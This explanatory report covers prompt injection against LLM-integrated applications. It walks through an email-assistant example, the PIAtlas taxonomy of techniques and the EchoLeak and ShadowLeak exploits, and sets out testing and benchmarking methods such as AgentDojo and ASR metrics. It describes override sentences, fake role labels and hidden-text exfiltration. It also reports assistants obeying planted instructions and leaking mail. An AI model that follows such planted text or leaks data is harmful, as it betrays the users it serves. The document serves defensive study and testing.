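# Known and unknown prompt injection attacks on applications built on language models, and how each is tested

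## How an application comes to obey text it was meant to read

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). The attacker writes instructions and arranges for the model to read them, and the model follows them as though they came from the software's developer or user. The targets are LLM-integrated applications, which are programs that combine a developer's instructions, a user's request and outside text into a prompt, then act on the model's reply. Examples include email assistants, coding agents and customer-support chatbots. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, attributes both the power and the weakness of these programs to one design choice: any text in the model's input can in principle influence what the model does next.

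### One request through an email assistant

For example, an assistant that manages a mailbox might have a page of standing instructions from its developer, telling it to answer questions about the user's mail, be brief, and keep the instructions confidential. A user asks it to summarize the day's unread messages. There are three, and one is from a stranger.

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and continues it with more tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library for running language models, describes how a conversation becomes such a sequence. The software starts with a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for directions on how the model should act, "user" for the person typing, and "assistant" for the model. It joins the messages in order, adding control tokens that show where each begins and whose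 it is. For many models, it also adds control tokens at the end to open the assistant's turn. Without these, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A model learns what control tokens mean only through training, and two chat models trained from the same base model can use different ones.

The assistant needs tools to do more than talk. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulated environment for testing such assistants, which follows a tool-use pattern that many model developers offer. The prompt includes documentation for every available tool; AgentDojo's office workspace has 24 tools, for email, calendar and cloud storage. The model uses a tool by writing a function call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and its inputs. The application runs the call and adds the result to the sequence, and the model continues from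 there.

Summarizing unread mail therefore takes two rounds. In the first, the model writes a call to the mail-reading tool, and the application fetches the three messages and appends their text. In the second, the model writes the summary and the application displays it. Harder requests take more rounds, and some AgentDojo tasks need up to 18 calls.

After the first round, the sequence holds the stranger's words alongside the developer's and the user's. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the ranking developers intend, in which system text outranks the user's text and the model should treat text from a tool as information, never as commands. Suppose that the stranger's message contains, below some ordinary business text, a sentence asking the assistant to forward the user's password-reset emails to an outside address. The software has worked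 correctly so far, since the mail server accepted an email and the application fetched it because the user wanted to know about unread mail. If the model treats the sentence as part of its task, its next reply contains a call to the mail-sending tool. The application runs that call like any other, because nothing in the call records whose sentence led to it.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains that an application can obey text it was meant to read because everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", and models cannot reliably use an instruction's source to judge how much weight it deserves. He called the attacker's odds "very good" rather than certain because the same model can respond differently to the same text.

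Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as a context *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩. In the email assistant, *s* (the system prompt) is the developer's page of instructions, *u* (the user message) is the request for a summary, and *d* (the data) is the text of the three emails, each one a segment *d*₁, *d*₂ or *d*₃. The model should follow *s* and *u* and treat *d* purely as material. The attacker contributes the injected text *x*. A fixed judging rule then looks at the model's reply *R* and decides whether it achieves the attacker's objective *O*, against the rules in *s* or the wishes in *u*. Since replies vary from run to run, the attacker's problem is to find the *x* that makes this probability as high as possible:

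Pr[Judge(*R*, *O*) = true]

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types *x* into *u*. For example, someone with an account on the email assistant might try to make it recite the developer's confidential instructions. In an indirect injection, a third party plants *x* in a segment of *d*, as the stranger did, and the user who asked for the summary is the victim.

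The direct form was discovered first. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the company reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. It drew public attention in September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, was told to translate a passage into French but followed an instruction inside the passage and printed a taunt instead. It did so even after Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain such tricks. The next day, 12 September, Willison (2022) pointed out in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that developers were already building products by joining their own instructions to a user's text. He named the attack after SQL injection, in which text supplied by a user runs as a database command. Willison later credited the term to a Twitter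 user, @himbodhisattva, who had written of "a prompt-injection attack" on 13 May.

Within days, Twitter users got a recruitment startup's bot to recite its own instructions in public. The bot used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work.

In all of these cases the person typing was the attacker. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which the person typing is innocent. They placed instructions on a web page in text that human visitors could not see, and these affected Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, when a user had it read the page from the browser's sidebar. They coined the term "indirect prompt injection" and listed other ways such text could reach an application, including emails sent to a personal assistant and code that a programming assistant reads from a public repository.

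One route on their list fits neither definition neatly. An attacker can hide *x* in a passage on a website, and a user who copies the passage into a chatbot unknowingly delivers the attack. The text is then part of *u*, but the user is the victim. Damianakis and Psounis summarise how several vendors rank the channels that a model reads. They put text quoted inside a user's message in the lowest tier, with web pages and tool outputs, which in effect treats it as *d*. They caution that the ranking summarises vendors' documents and that no common standard exists.

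### What the harm depends on

An injection that the model obeys may still achieve little. Willison names three conditions that together allow an attacker to steal data: the application has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker can write, and it can send information out. An email assistant meets all three, because the mailbox is private, anyone who knows the address can write to it, and the assistant can send mail. By June 2025 Willison had listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts. He notes that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route the data took out, which leaves the model just as likely to follow planted text. Blocking every route is also hard. An assistant with no sending tool can still leak data if it can load an image from a web address or show the user a link to click, because the address can contain the stolen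 data. In 2025 the EchoLeak exploit extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, without a click from the victim. Damianakis and Psounis list it among the exploits that vendors have confirmed.

A planted instruction can also do damage without sending data out, for example by deleting the mailbox. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, concedes that his three conditions do not cover such cases. He prefers the "Agents Rule of Two", which Meta published in October 2025. Under this rule, an assistant that works without human supervision should have at most two of these properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy input; it can access sensitive systems or private data; it can change things or communicate externally. The email assistant has all three, so a person should approve what it does.

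Willison then found a gap in this rule too, since an assistant that reads untrustworthy input and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that the second property covers every sensitive system, so an assistant without it can change only things that do not matter. Meta nonetheless changed the label on the permitted pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

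An attacker can exploit even an assistant that can only read and summarise. Greshake and colleagues observed that injected text can make a model misreport what a document or an email contains, and the user may never notice, having asked for a summary to avoid reading the original. They also foresaw that an assistant that can send mail as well as read it could copy the injected text into its outgoing messages and so spread it to other people's assistants.

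### Injection and jailbreaking

A jailbreak attacks a model's safety training to obtain content the model has learned to refuse, as when a user coaxes the email assistant into explaining how to make a weapon. The stranger who sent the email wants the assistant only to forward a message. The assistant does this routinely, so training it to refuse dangerous content does little to make it refuse here.

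Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its mechanism, in which attacker-written text overrides the instructions in *s* or *u*. By this definition, a harmful request sent to a model with no developer's instructions cannot be an injection, however the attacker phrases it. Making a translation tool write computer code is an injection and breaks only the application's rules. Some attacks are both. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead define a jailbreak as a user working against the model's designer, and an injection as a bad actor working against the user. Their definition fits the stranger's email well but does not clearly cover a user who extracts the developer's confidential instructions, so the definition by mechanism is more useful here.

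People use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" more loosely outside research papers. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard references, the OWASP list of top risks for LLM applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. Willison (2024) had already complained that people confused the two terms. He worries that developers who think prompt injection means getting a chatbot to give rude or dangerous answers will see it as an embarrassment for the model vendor and leave an email assistant they are building unprotected.

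### How testers count success

In the AgentDojo benchmark, the user task is what the legitimate user asked for, here the summary. The injection task is what the attacker wants done, here forwarding password-reset emails. Each pairing of a user task with an injection task makes one test case. In the 2024 release, the office workspace had 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which made 240 cases, and three other settings (a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank) brought the total to 629. The environment now has over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

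To run a case, the tester inserts the injected text at a marked place inside realistic content, such as the body of an email, and gives the assistant the user task. A small program then checks the simulated mailbox to see whether the assistant sent the forbidden message. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the assistant might also hijack the judge.

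The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the assistant carries out the injection task. If it forwards the emails in 60 of 240 cases, the ASR is 25%. The ASR means little without benign utility, the share of user tasks that the assistant completes when nobody is attacking it, because an assistant that never does anything has an ASR of zero. A low ASR can also reflect incompetence. Among the models of 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, and they suggested that weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it. AgentDojo therefore also runs each injection task by itself, as an ordinary request, to check whether the model can do it.

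Because an attacker can send more than one email, testers also report ASR@k, the share of cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are rarely independent, so testers should measure ASR@k directly instead of deriving it from the single-attempt rate.

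Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses, and the attackers may be people or programs. They can use a fixed attack set, which contains injected emails they wrote in advance and replay unchanged against every assistant. In an adaptive attack, they revise the email based on how the assistant or its defence responds. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo to accept new attacks because, they write, it is extremely easy to build a defence that thwarts any specific one. Suppose the email assistant's developer adds a filter that discards every message containing the word "forward". If every email in a fixed set uses that word, the set's ASR is now zero, but an adaptive attacker can try a synonym.

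## What makes an injection known or unknown

An attack is known if it matches an entry in a stated list at a stated level of detail, and unknown otherwise. The list shows whose knowledge counts, and the level of detail sets how closely an attack must match. For example, if an attacker replaces the word "forward" in an injected email with a synonym, the new email matches no earlier copy but relies on a trick that every tester has seen. If the list includes the original email, the new one is unknown when compared by exact wording but known when compared by technique.

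### Known to whom

The public can know about the attacks that researchers, competition organizers and victims have published. An application's owner may know about fewer attacks, or more, since a company that receives a private bug report can learn of an attack months before it is published. Developers train a detector, which is a filter that labels text as an injection, on examples they had by some date, so its training data lacks later attacks, however famous they have become. The model has separate training data, including web text that may contain published attacks. Its developer may also have added adversarial training, which is further training on attacks that worked so that the model learns to ignore them.

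Outsiders can usually check only the public list of attacks. If a model ignores a published attack, they cannot tell whether it learned to ignore that particular text or would have ignored the attack in any wording.

The public list is also far from complete. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into PICorpus, which has 444,498 distinct entries and is, to their knowledge, the largest freely redistributable collection of injections. They note that the security company Lakera has over 40 million submissions in the private logs of Gandalf, a game in which players try to get a model to reveal a secret.

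Many listed attacks do not work. In two competitions whose organizers released the outcomes, only 4,381 of 196,196 distinct submissions (2.2%) achieved their objective. A match with PICorpus therefore shows that someone has tried the text before, but it is little evidence of whether the text is dangerous.

### Known at what level

Damianakis and Psounis removed duplicates from PICorpus by comparing records byte for byte, so two records that differed only in spacing counted as distinct. This still eliminated 48.8% of the 868,374 records they had gathered. Under the same rule, an attacker can turn a known attack into an unknown one by adding a space, though this is harder when attacks are compared at a broader level.

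| Level | What two attacks must share | Entries in the public list | What makes an attack unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | Every character | 444,498 (PICorpus) | One extra space |
| Template | The wording around the attacker's request | 63,529 (PICorpus) | New wording around the request |
| Technique | The way of building the text so that the model complies | 34 (PIAtlas) | A way of building it that nobody has listed |
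| Class | The part of the text that the technique changes | 6 (PIAtlas) | Working through a part that no class covers |

Two emails share a template if they differ only in the request, for example, if one asks the assistant to forward password resets and the other asks it to delete the calendar. The count of templates is rough because it covers only the records in which Damianakis and Psounis could separate the request from the surrounding text, and because it depends on where they drew the line between the two. One benchmark, ASB, supplies 2,000 templates, but these are five versions of the surrounding text combined with 400 tool names.

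### The PIAtlas list

Damianakis and Psounis published PIAtlas, the fullest public list of techniques, in October 2026. They built it by keeping the attacker's request fixed and asking what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply, rather than by sorting attacks into groups. The request might be, for example, that an email assistant send meeting notes to an outside address.

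The distinction used here between known and unknown injections rests on a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction it finds in its input. In this account, the model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against its other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request within a situation, and chooses a form of response. Each step depends on a different part of the text, and each part defines a class.

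| Class (number of techniques) | Part of the text it changes | Model property it exploits | How a stranger's email might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation (7) | The instruction itself | Training to follow instructions; weak separation of instructions from data | Declares the developer's rules cancelled |
| Structural spoofing (5) | The apparent source | Trust in the conversation's format, such as role labels and control tokens | Imitates a message from the system |
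| Obfuscation (8) | Legibility to inspection | Ability to read encoded, translated or reworded text that filters and training examples rarely cover | Puts the request in code |
| Social engineering (7) | The reason to comply | Susceptibility to social pressure, learned from human writing; trained helpfulness | Claims that an auditor needs the messages |
| Scenario framing (4) | The situation, meaning the world or role in which the model acts | Behaviour tied to the trained assistant role; skill at role play | Claims that the mailbox is a simulation |
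| Output coercion (3) | The form of the response | Trained response formats; a tendency to continue what it has begun | Dictates how the reply must open |

When two classes look alike, the part of the text that carries the attack determines which one applies. A false claim of authority is structural spoofing if the attacker uses a fake role label, and social engineering if the claim is in ordinary prose. The 34 techniques have 131 sub-techniques, which are recognizable forms that a technique takes in real text. Authority claims, for instance, include posing as an administrator or as the user who set the task. Most attacks use several techniques at once, and the median benchmark template combines three, from two classes.

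*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a paper on automated red-teaming, cites studies of models' internal workings that support parts of this account. For example, models represent injected text written in the user's style as user text, even inside markers for tool output, and they encode refusal separately from the judgment that a request is harmful. These findings give the classes some basis in how models work, but they do not show that a model makes exactly six decisions. The PIAtlas paper calls the number six a heuristic and says that merging social engineering with scenario framing would still make sense.

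To see which techniques people use, Damianakis and Psounis had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, label 8,663 templates. Of these, 4,663 came from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant. The model received the 34 techniques, named every one it found in a template and quoted the words that showed it. Damianakis then labelled 300 of the templates by hand without seeing the model's answers. Agreement was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, on a measure that penalizes both missing and extra labels and equals 1 when the labels are identical.

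These averages obscure some disagreement. The model and the human chose exactly the same classes for 87.3% of the templates but exactly the same techniques for only 56%. Only one person did the checking, so it isn't known how often two people would agree. This makes any claim that an attack is known or unknown at the level of techniques less certain.

The labelling could not have revealed a new technique either. The model chose from a closed list, and because every injection contains an instruction, text that fits no other label counts as instruction manipulation. The model would probably have labelled a new kind of template as a plain command.

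A new class can enter PIAtlas if it meets four conditions. It must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers. It must be impossible to restate as a technique of an existing class without changing the mechanism. It must recur in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents. Finally, it must be the target of a different kind of defence from those for the existing classes. A candidate that fails either of the first two conditions becomes a technique or sub-technique. The conditions on recurrence and defence keep the list stable but slow to change. An attack that worked through a seventh part of the text would have no class until it had appeared in three independent sources or incidents and, if the fourth condition is read literally, until someone had a defence against it.

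### Is little new, or are the classes broad?

Damianakis and Psounis compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes, which had 1,488 categories between them. Of these, 709 describe something other than how the injected text is built, such as the attacker's goal or the delivery route, so they don't test whether PIAtlas's six classes are enough. The other 779 all fitted into those six classes.

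This could mean that attackers keep returning to a few ideas. The schemes came from academics, companies, standards bodies and competitions between 2022 and 2026. Several constructions presented as new look familiar on inspection. For instance, gradual escalation over many turns relies on the old sales tactic of securing small agreements before a large one.

But broad classes would produce the same result. Instruction manipulation covers any attack that fits no other class. PIAtlas does not classify attacks by delivery, goal or how they were found, so an attack that is new only in those respects can't count against it. The earlier schemes are also a weak independent test, because Damianakis and Psounis knew of the published attacks when they derived the classes, and the schemes describe only attacks that had already been found. Damianakis and Psounis call the comparison evidence, not proof.

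The comparison shows that six mechanisms can describe what people have published, but not how often new techniques appear. PIAtlas explicitly leaves its lists of techniques for instruction manipulation and social engineering open to additions, and the copy used in AUTOPI has 132 sub-techniques, while the PIAtlas paper has 131. A better test would be to freeze the list of techniques on some date and count how many later attacks needed an addition.

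### Why no list of strings can be complete

Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 10⁵ tokens and that an injection is 50 tokens long. The attacker has 10⁵ choices at each of 50 positions, so the number of possible strings is

(10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰

A tester who tried a billion strings a second for a billion years would get through about 3 × 10²⁵ of the 10²⁵⁰ strings. Nearly all of those strings are noise, so 10²⁵⁰ is not an estimate of how many attacks exist. But testing every string is impossible, and most possible attacks, counted as exact strings, will always be unknown.

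Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that successful injection strings cluster by technique. Paraphrasing an attack would then produce others that use the same technique, but small edits would rarely produce one that uses a different technique. If they are right, a tester can cover much of the space of attacks by trying every known technique and varying the wording of each. The attacks missed would be those that use techniques nobody has tried.

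They tested part of this idea with sentence encoders, models that turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. They encoded the 4,663 benchmark templates without the attackers' requests, grouped them into 33 clusters by similarity, and scored how well the clusters matched the technique labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. An encoder instructed to represent rhetorical strategy instead of topic scored 0.51. The same encoder scored 0.36 without the instruction, and grouping the templates by source benchmark scored 0.40.

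Technique does affect a template's text, but other things affect it more. Two templates from different benchmarks with identical techniques landed in the same cluster only 0.2% of the time, against 4.8% for pairs picked at random. Each benchmark's writing style seems to affect the clustering more than technique does. The experiment also did not consider whether a template works on any model, so the conjecture, which is about working attacks, remains untested in the form that matters most to a tester.

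### Hard cases

A paraphrase is a new string, and also a new template if it changes the wording around the request. It should be an old technique, but PIAtlas lists rewording as a separate technique, under obfuscation. Its example of a synonym swap replaces everyday words in a request with other everyday words. A labeller could call the result a plain command or a reworded one, depending on which version came first. Under either label, the paraphrase uses a known technique.

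Translating an attack into another language also produces a new string by a listed technique, but here whether the attack counts as known depends more on whose list is used. Detectors often cover mainly plain English, so a translated copy of a famous attack can be unknown to the detector even though the model behind it can still process the text easily. If the attacker instead asks the model to translate a passage that contains the request, PIAtlas classifies this as instruction manipulation, because the attacker has disguised the request as material for a harmless task.

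An application's owner is most likely to disagree with PIAtlas's classification when an old technique arrives through a new channel. Injected text can now reach some assistants through tool descriptions from outside servers, memories kept between sessions and messages from other assistants. PIAtlas classifies the text as familiar if its construction is familiar, whichever route it takes. An owner whose detector scans only emails has good reason to see the attack as new. Damianakis and Psounis mapped thirteen incidents disclosed between 2024 and 2026 onto their classes and found that none needed more than three. They also observed that the delivery was the decisive trick in many of these incidents. Researchers at Brave, a browser maker, hijacked the AI browser Perplexity Comet by hiding a plain command, the simplest technique in PIAtlas, behind a spoiler tag on Reddit.

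Training a model to resist injections can also be specific to a channel. In AUTOPI, Damianakis and Psounis cite an Anthropic report that training to recognize injections in tool results left early versions of a model more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pastes. A list of known attacks is therefore more useful to a tester if it records the channel as well as the technique.

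A new combination of old techniques is known if the list of known attacks consists of techniques, but unknown if it consists of combinations. Listing combinations would leave most of those a tester could assemble unknown, because 34 techniques can form 5,984 sets of three, and the 4,663 benchmark templates contain only 631 distinct sets of any size. Listing techniques is more practical, but it can make an application seem better protected than it is. For example, an email that encodes a fake role label could get past both a filter that catches fake role labels and one that catches encoded requests.

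Finally, some attackers use an optimizer, a program that searches for a string that makes a model more likely to comply. The result can be gibberish. PIAtlas classifies the string by its appearance rather than by how it was found, usually as a "non-semantic sequence" under obfuscation. Any meaningless string that an optimizer finds, now or in the future, therefore counts as known at the level of techniques, even though two such strings may share no characters and may work on different models. The label gives a tester almost no information, so it would be better to record the string itself and the model it works on. A detector can still catch such a string without having a copy, because gibberish is improbable text and software can measure how improbable a text is.

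### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows that the same attack can count as either known or unknown. Aim Labs, a security research group, discovered it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that the attack took a single crafted email and evaded a classifier Microsoft had deployed to catch injections. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

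The email's exact text was presumably new to everyone except Aim Labs, and so was its template, but its techniques look ordinary. Damianakis and Psounis found that it addressed its instructions to the human recipient instead of the assistant, presented them as routine steps, and gave compliance as a reason not to mention the email. These techniques are indirect phrasing, task embedding and pretext, respectively, and PIAtlas has entries for all three.

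But PIAtlas appeared more than a year after EchoLeak, and its sub-techniques can be based on disclosed incidents, so the entries that EchoLeak matches may be partly based on EchoLeak itself. A match shows that an attack was already known only if the list is older than the attack. The classes of technique were more clearly known already, because the email used instruction manipulation and social engineering, and both were in print well before 2025. The earlier schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compared include a 2024 catalogue of 40 persuasion techniques by Zeng and colleagues.

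Microsoft also had reason to know the pattern. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes a vulnerability in the same product, found in February 2024 and fixed that July. As in EchoLeak, an email carried the injection, and Copilot searched the user's inbox for sensitive information and put it in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, the attack required the user to click the link.

People who wrote about EchoLeak disagreed about how new it was. Willison (2025) called it "an extended variant" of the data thefts familiar from other products. The researchers attributed it to a "new exploitation technique", which they named LLM Scope Violation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Much of this disagreement is about how specifically to describe the attack. It followed an old pattern of data theft but took a new route through Microsoft 365 Copilot, getting past its classifier without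 the user clicking anything.

Microsoft, which owns the application, knew of the attack about five months before the public did. Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finalized its patch in May, and the report came out on 11 June. Nobody outside the company can say whether the attack was unknown relative to the classifier's training data. The classifier's failure to catch it does not settle the question, since a detector can also miss kinds of attack it was trained to catch.

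### Signatures and zero-days

Ordinary software security has terms for known and unknown threats. A signature is a pattern taken from known malicious software, which an antivirus program looks for in new files. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers learn of before the vendor has a fix ready. The name refers to the zero days the vendor has had to prepare one.

EchoLeak fits this vocabulary fairly well. It has a catalogue number, and Microsoft had a fix before the details came out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5. Microsoft reported no known use of it against customers.

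An unknown prompt injection differs from a zero-day in what a fix achieves. A zero-day is an unknown flaw, and once the vendor repairs it, attacks that depend on it fail on every updated machine. Prompt injection exploits a model's weak separation of instructions from data, which has been public knowledge since 2022. Only the next text or route that exploits it is unknown. Microsoft closed one route for stealing mail through Copilot in July 2024, and six months later Aim Labs reported another.

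Fixing an attack in one product also does not fix similar attacks in others. In June 2025, the month EchoLeak became public, researchers reported ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions told the agent to find sensitive mail and send it to the attacker's web address. The agent made the request from the service's own servers, so it might not appear in the records of the user's browser or the employer's monitoring tools. The fix followed in early August.

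Signatures are also poorly suited to injections, because a filter that matches exact strings or templates is easier to evade than its antivirus counterpart. Malware authors disguise their files to defeat signature matching, but each disguised file must still run as a program. An injection only has to make sense to a model, and models can interpret synonyms, misspellings and dozens of languages.

A software exploit usually works on some versions of a program and fails on others, and the vendor can establish which. But an injection may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and the same forged role label can work on one model and not on another. A developer who replaces the model behind an email assistant has to rerun the attacks that failed on the old model, because they may succeed on the new one.

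## Replaying known attacks

A replay test runs a fixed set of attacks against an application and counts how many succeed. Each attack takes one run of the application, and testers can compare results from month to month because the attacks stay the same. Researchers most often run replay tests in AgentDojo, which Damianakis and Psounis call the de facto standard of the research literature.

### One case from start to finish

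The tester first picks a user task and an injection task. For example, the user might ask for a count and summary of their appointments on a certain day, while the attacker wants the assistant to email a security code to an outside address. The tester then inserts the attacker's request into a stored template. AgentDojo's stock template is a note inside a tag that labels the note as a notice to the model. In the note, the attacker poses as the user and tells the assistant to do the injection task before anything else.

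The tester has to put the note where the assistant will read it. Otherwise, a failed attack might mean only that the assistant never opened the item containing the note. AgentDojo stores the tool calls that solve each user task, so the tester knows which items a competent assistant will open and can choose one that an outsider could have written, such as the description of a calendar invitation.

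Next, the tester gives the assistant the user's request in a fresh copy of the simulated workspace and lets it finish. One program then checks whether any outgoing message contains the code, and another checks whether the assistant did what the user asked. The tester records both results and repeats the process with the next pair.

Over many cases, these records give the ASR and the utility under attack, which is the share of cases in which the assistant completes the user task without side effects from the attacker. Comparing this with benign utility matters because an injection that fails to steal anything can still disrupt the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that most 2024 models lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models and 26,220 attack runs without defences, average utility on a unit-testing task was 44.4%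 without an attack and 21.1% with one.

The version of AgentDojo that Damianakis and Psounis used in 2026 has 949 pairs, 320 more than the 2024 release, and all the additions are in the office workspace. So an ASR from 2024 and one from 2026 average over different mixtures of cases, even if the attack is the same.

### From a résumé to a simulated office

Until late 2023, most work on prompt injection consisted of case studies, which gave no way to compare attacks. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a formal framework and a benchmark. Its main example is a hiring tool that gives a model an applicant's résumé and asks whether the applicant has enough experience with a programming library. An unqualified applicant adds a line telling the model to answer yes, perhaps in white text on a white page so that human readers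 don't see it.

In their notation, the user task consists of an instruction *sᵗ* and data *xᵗ*, and the injection task consists of an instruction *sᵉ* and data *xᵉ*. (Here *x* stands for data, not for the injected text as earlier.) An attack is a function *A* that turns the clean data into compromised data:

*x̃* = *A*(*xᵗ*, *sᵉ*, *xᵉ*)

The application then sends the model *sᵗ* ⊕ *x̃*, where ⊕ joins two strings end to end. Because an attack is a function, a tester can store it once and apply it to any pair of tasks.

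Liu and colleagues defined five such functions. The naive attack only appends the injection task to the data. The other four insert something before it: a special character such as a line break (*c*), a sentence telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions (*i*), a false answer that makes the user task look finished (*r*), or all of these together. They called the last one the combined attack:

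*x̃* = *xᵗ* ⊕ *c* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *c* ⊕ *i* ⊕ *sᵉ* ⊕ *xᵉ*

Open-Prompt-Injection is a released set of attacks and seven language tasks, including spam detection and summarization. Each task serves as both user task and injection task, which makes 49 pairs. On GPT-4, the naive attack scored 0.62 out of 1 and the false-answer attack scored 0.70. The combined attack did better than the others on nearly every pair.

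These scores measure how well the model performed the injection task, so a hijacked model that gets the task wrong scores low. Liu and colleagues also compared each hijacked reply with the same model's reply to the injection task alone. Across ten models of the time, the combined attack scored 0.62 for performance and 0.78 for this match. The difference suggests that models often obeyed the attacker but got the answer wrong.

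Open-Prompt-Injection tests only what a model writes, and AgentDojo extended the method to what an assistant does with tools. According to *PIArena* (2026), a later benchmark, many benchmarks use injection tasks unrelated to the surrounding material, such as naming the world's longest river. PIArena instead has a language model write an injection task to suit each user task and its context.

*LongPIBench* (2026) reuses the five attacks from 2023 and adds a control that measures how often a model satisfies the attacker's goal without an injection. Apertus-8B, a small model, did so 2% of the time when summarizing emails, so an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% in that setting would not be evidence that an attack worked.

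### Laboratory tasks and developers' own prompts

*Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the user tasks in these tests resemble real ones. Its abstract describes 37 real-world applications, but seven are the laboratory tasks from Open-Prompt-Injection. The other 30 are system prompts that developers wrote for GPTs, which are customized versions of ChatGPT. Cui and colleagues ran these prompts without tools on models they chose themselves, and did not attack any live application.

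Cui and colleagues combined the 37 user tasks with 185 injection tasks and 21 attack instructions. Of the injection tasks, 86 are requests that a model would normally carry out, and 99 are requests that break usage policies, such as requests for help with fraud. The attack instructions are the five from Liu and colleagues and 16 more elaborate ones, many of which come from jailbreaks. This gives 37 × 185 × 21 = 143,745 combinations, which is the number of queries that Cui and colleagues report.

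The developers' prompts were easier to attack than the laboratory tasks on every model. On Llama 3 8B, the average ASR was 32.0% for the developers' prompts and 11.9% for the laboratory tasks. On GPT-5-mini, a model from 2025, the averages were 28.3% and 6.6%. Cui and colleagues attribute the gap to how open-ended the developers' prompts are. A prompt for a virtual-girlfriend chatbot had an ASR of 63%, while a spam detector, which is allowed to answer only "spam" or "not spam", had 6%.

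This explanation is plausible, but it raises a doubt about what counted as success. In one example, the chatbot analysed electric car sales when asked to. It was a companion whose prompt placed no limits on what users could ask, so answering an unexpected question may have been its intended behaviour. Cui and colleagues used a language model to judge the replies, and counted any that was relevant to the injection task and not a refusal. The judge agreed with human labels on 92% of the pairs in a test set, so a success rate as low as 6% could be largely judging errors. The finding is good evidence that narrow laboratory tasks understate how readily a model accepts an extra request, but weaker evidence about deployed applications, which may have filters, tools and permissions that the experiment left out.

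The five simple instructions from 2023 still worked on GPT-5-mini, with an average ASR of 32.1%, compared with 21.7% for the elaborate ones. Cui and colleagues suggest that simple instructions look more like ordinary requests, while safety training has taught models to recognize the elaborate ones. Models also resisted most of the injection tasks that broke usage policies. GPT-5-mini carried out 10.3% of these prohibited tasks, compared with 43.1% of the permitted ones, so a test that uses only prohibited tasks can make an application look safer than it is.

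### Replay as a regression test

GPT-5-mini was also easier to attack than the older GPT-4o-mini, with an overall ASR of 24.2% against 16.6%. A newer model may therefore be less safe than the one it replaces, and developers can check this with little effort by replaying known attacks before release. This is a regression test, which developers repeat after each change to check that they have not broken something that worked before. They have as much reason to run one after changing the system prompt, the tools or a filter as after changing the model.

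A fixed attack set suits this purpose because the attacks are identical before and after the change. The developer should keep the result of every case as well as the total, because a new system prompt might stop ten attacks and let in ten others, leaving the ASR unchanged. A single result can also change by chance, since a model's replies vary. Liu and colleagues reduced this variation by fixing the random seed for open models and choosing a low-randomness setting for the others. An application's owner usually wants to test the settings users will get, so running the changed cases several times makes more sense. The owner should also check benign utility, because a prompt that makes an assistant treat every email as suspicious will lower the ASR but annoy users.

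Several open-source scanners automate this work. NVIDIA's garak sends a model batches of prompts, each aimed at a particular weakness, and runs programs that check the replies. Microsoft's PyRIT is a library for building such tests that can transform a stored prompt before sending it, such as by encoding it. With promptfoo, developers can define tests in a configuration file and run them automatically whenever the application's code changes. PyRIT and promptfoo can also have a language model write new attacks, so a scan report is easier to interpret if it separates stored attacks from generated ones. A developer also has to connect the scanner to the whole application, because sending prompts straight to the model would not test whether an instruction in an email can trigger the mail-sending tool.

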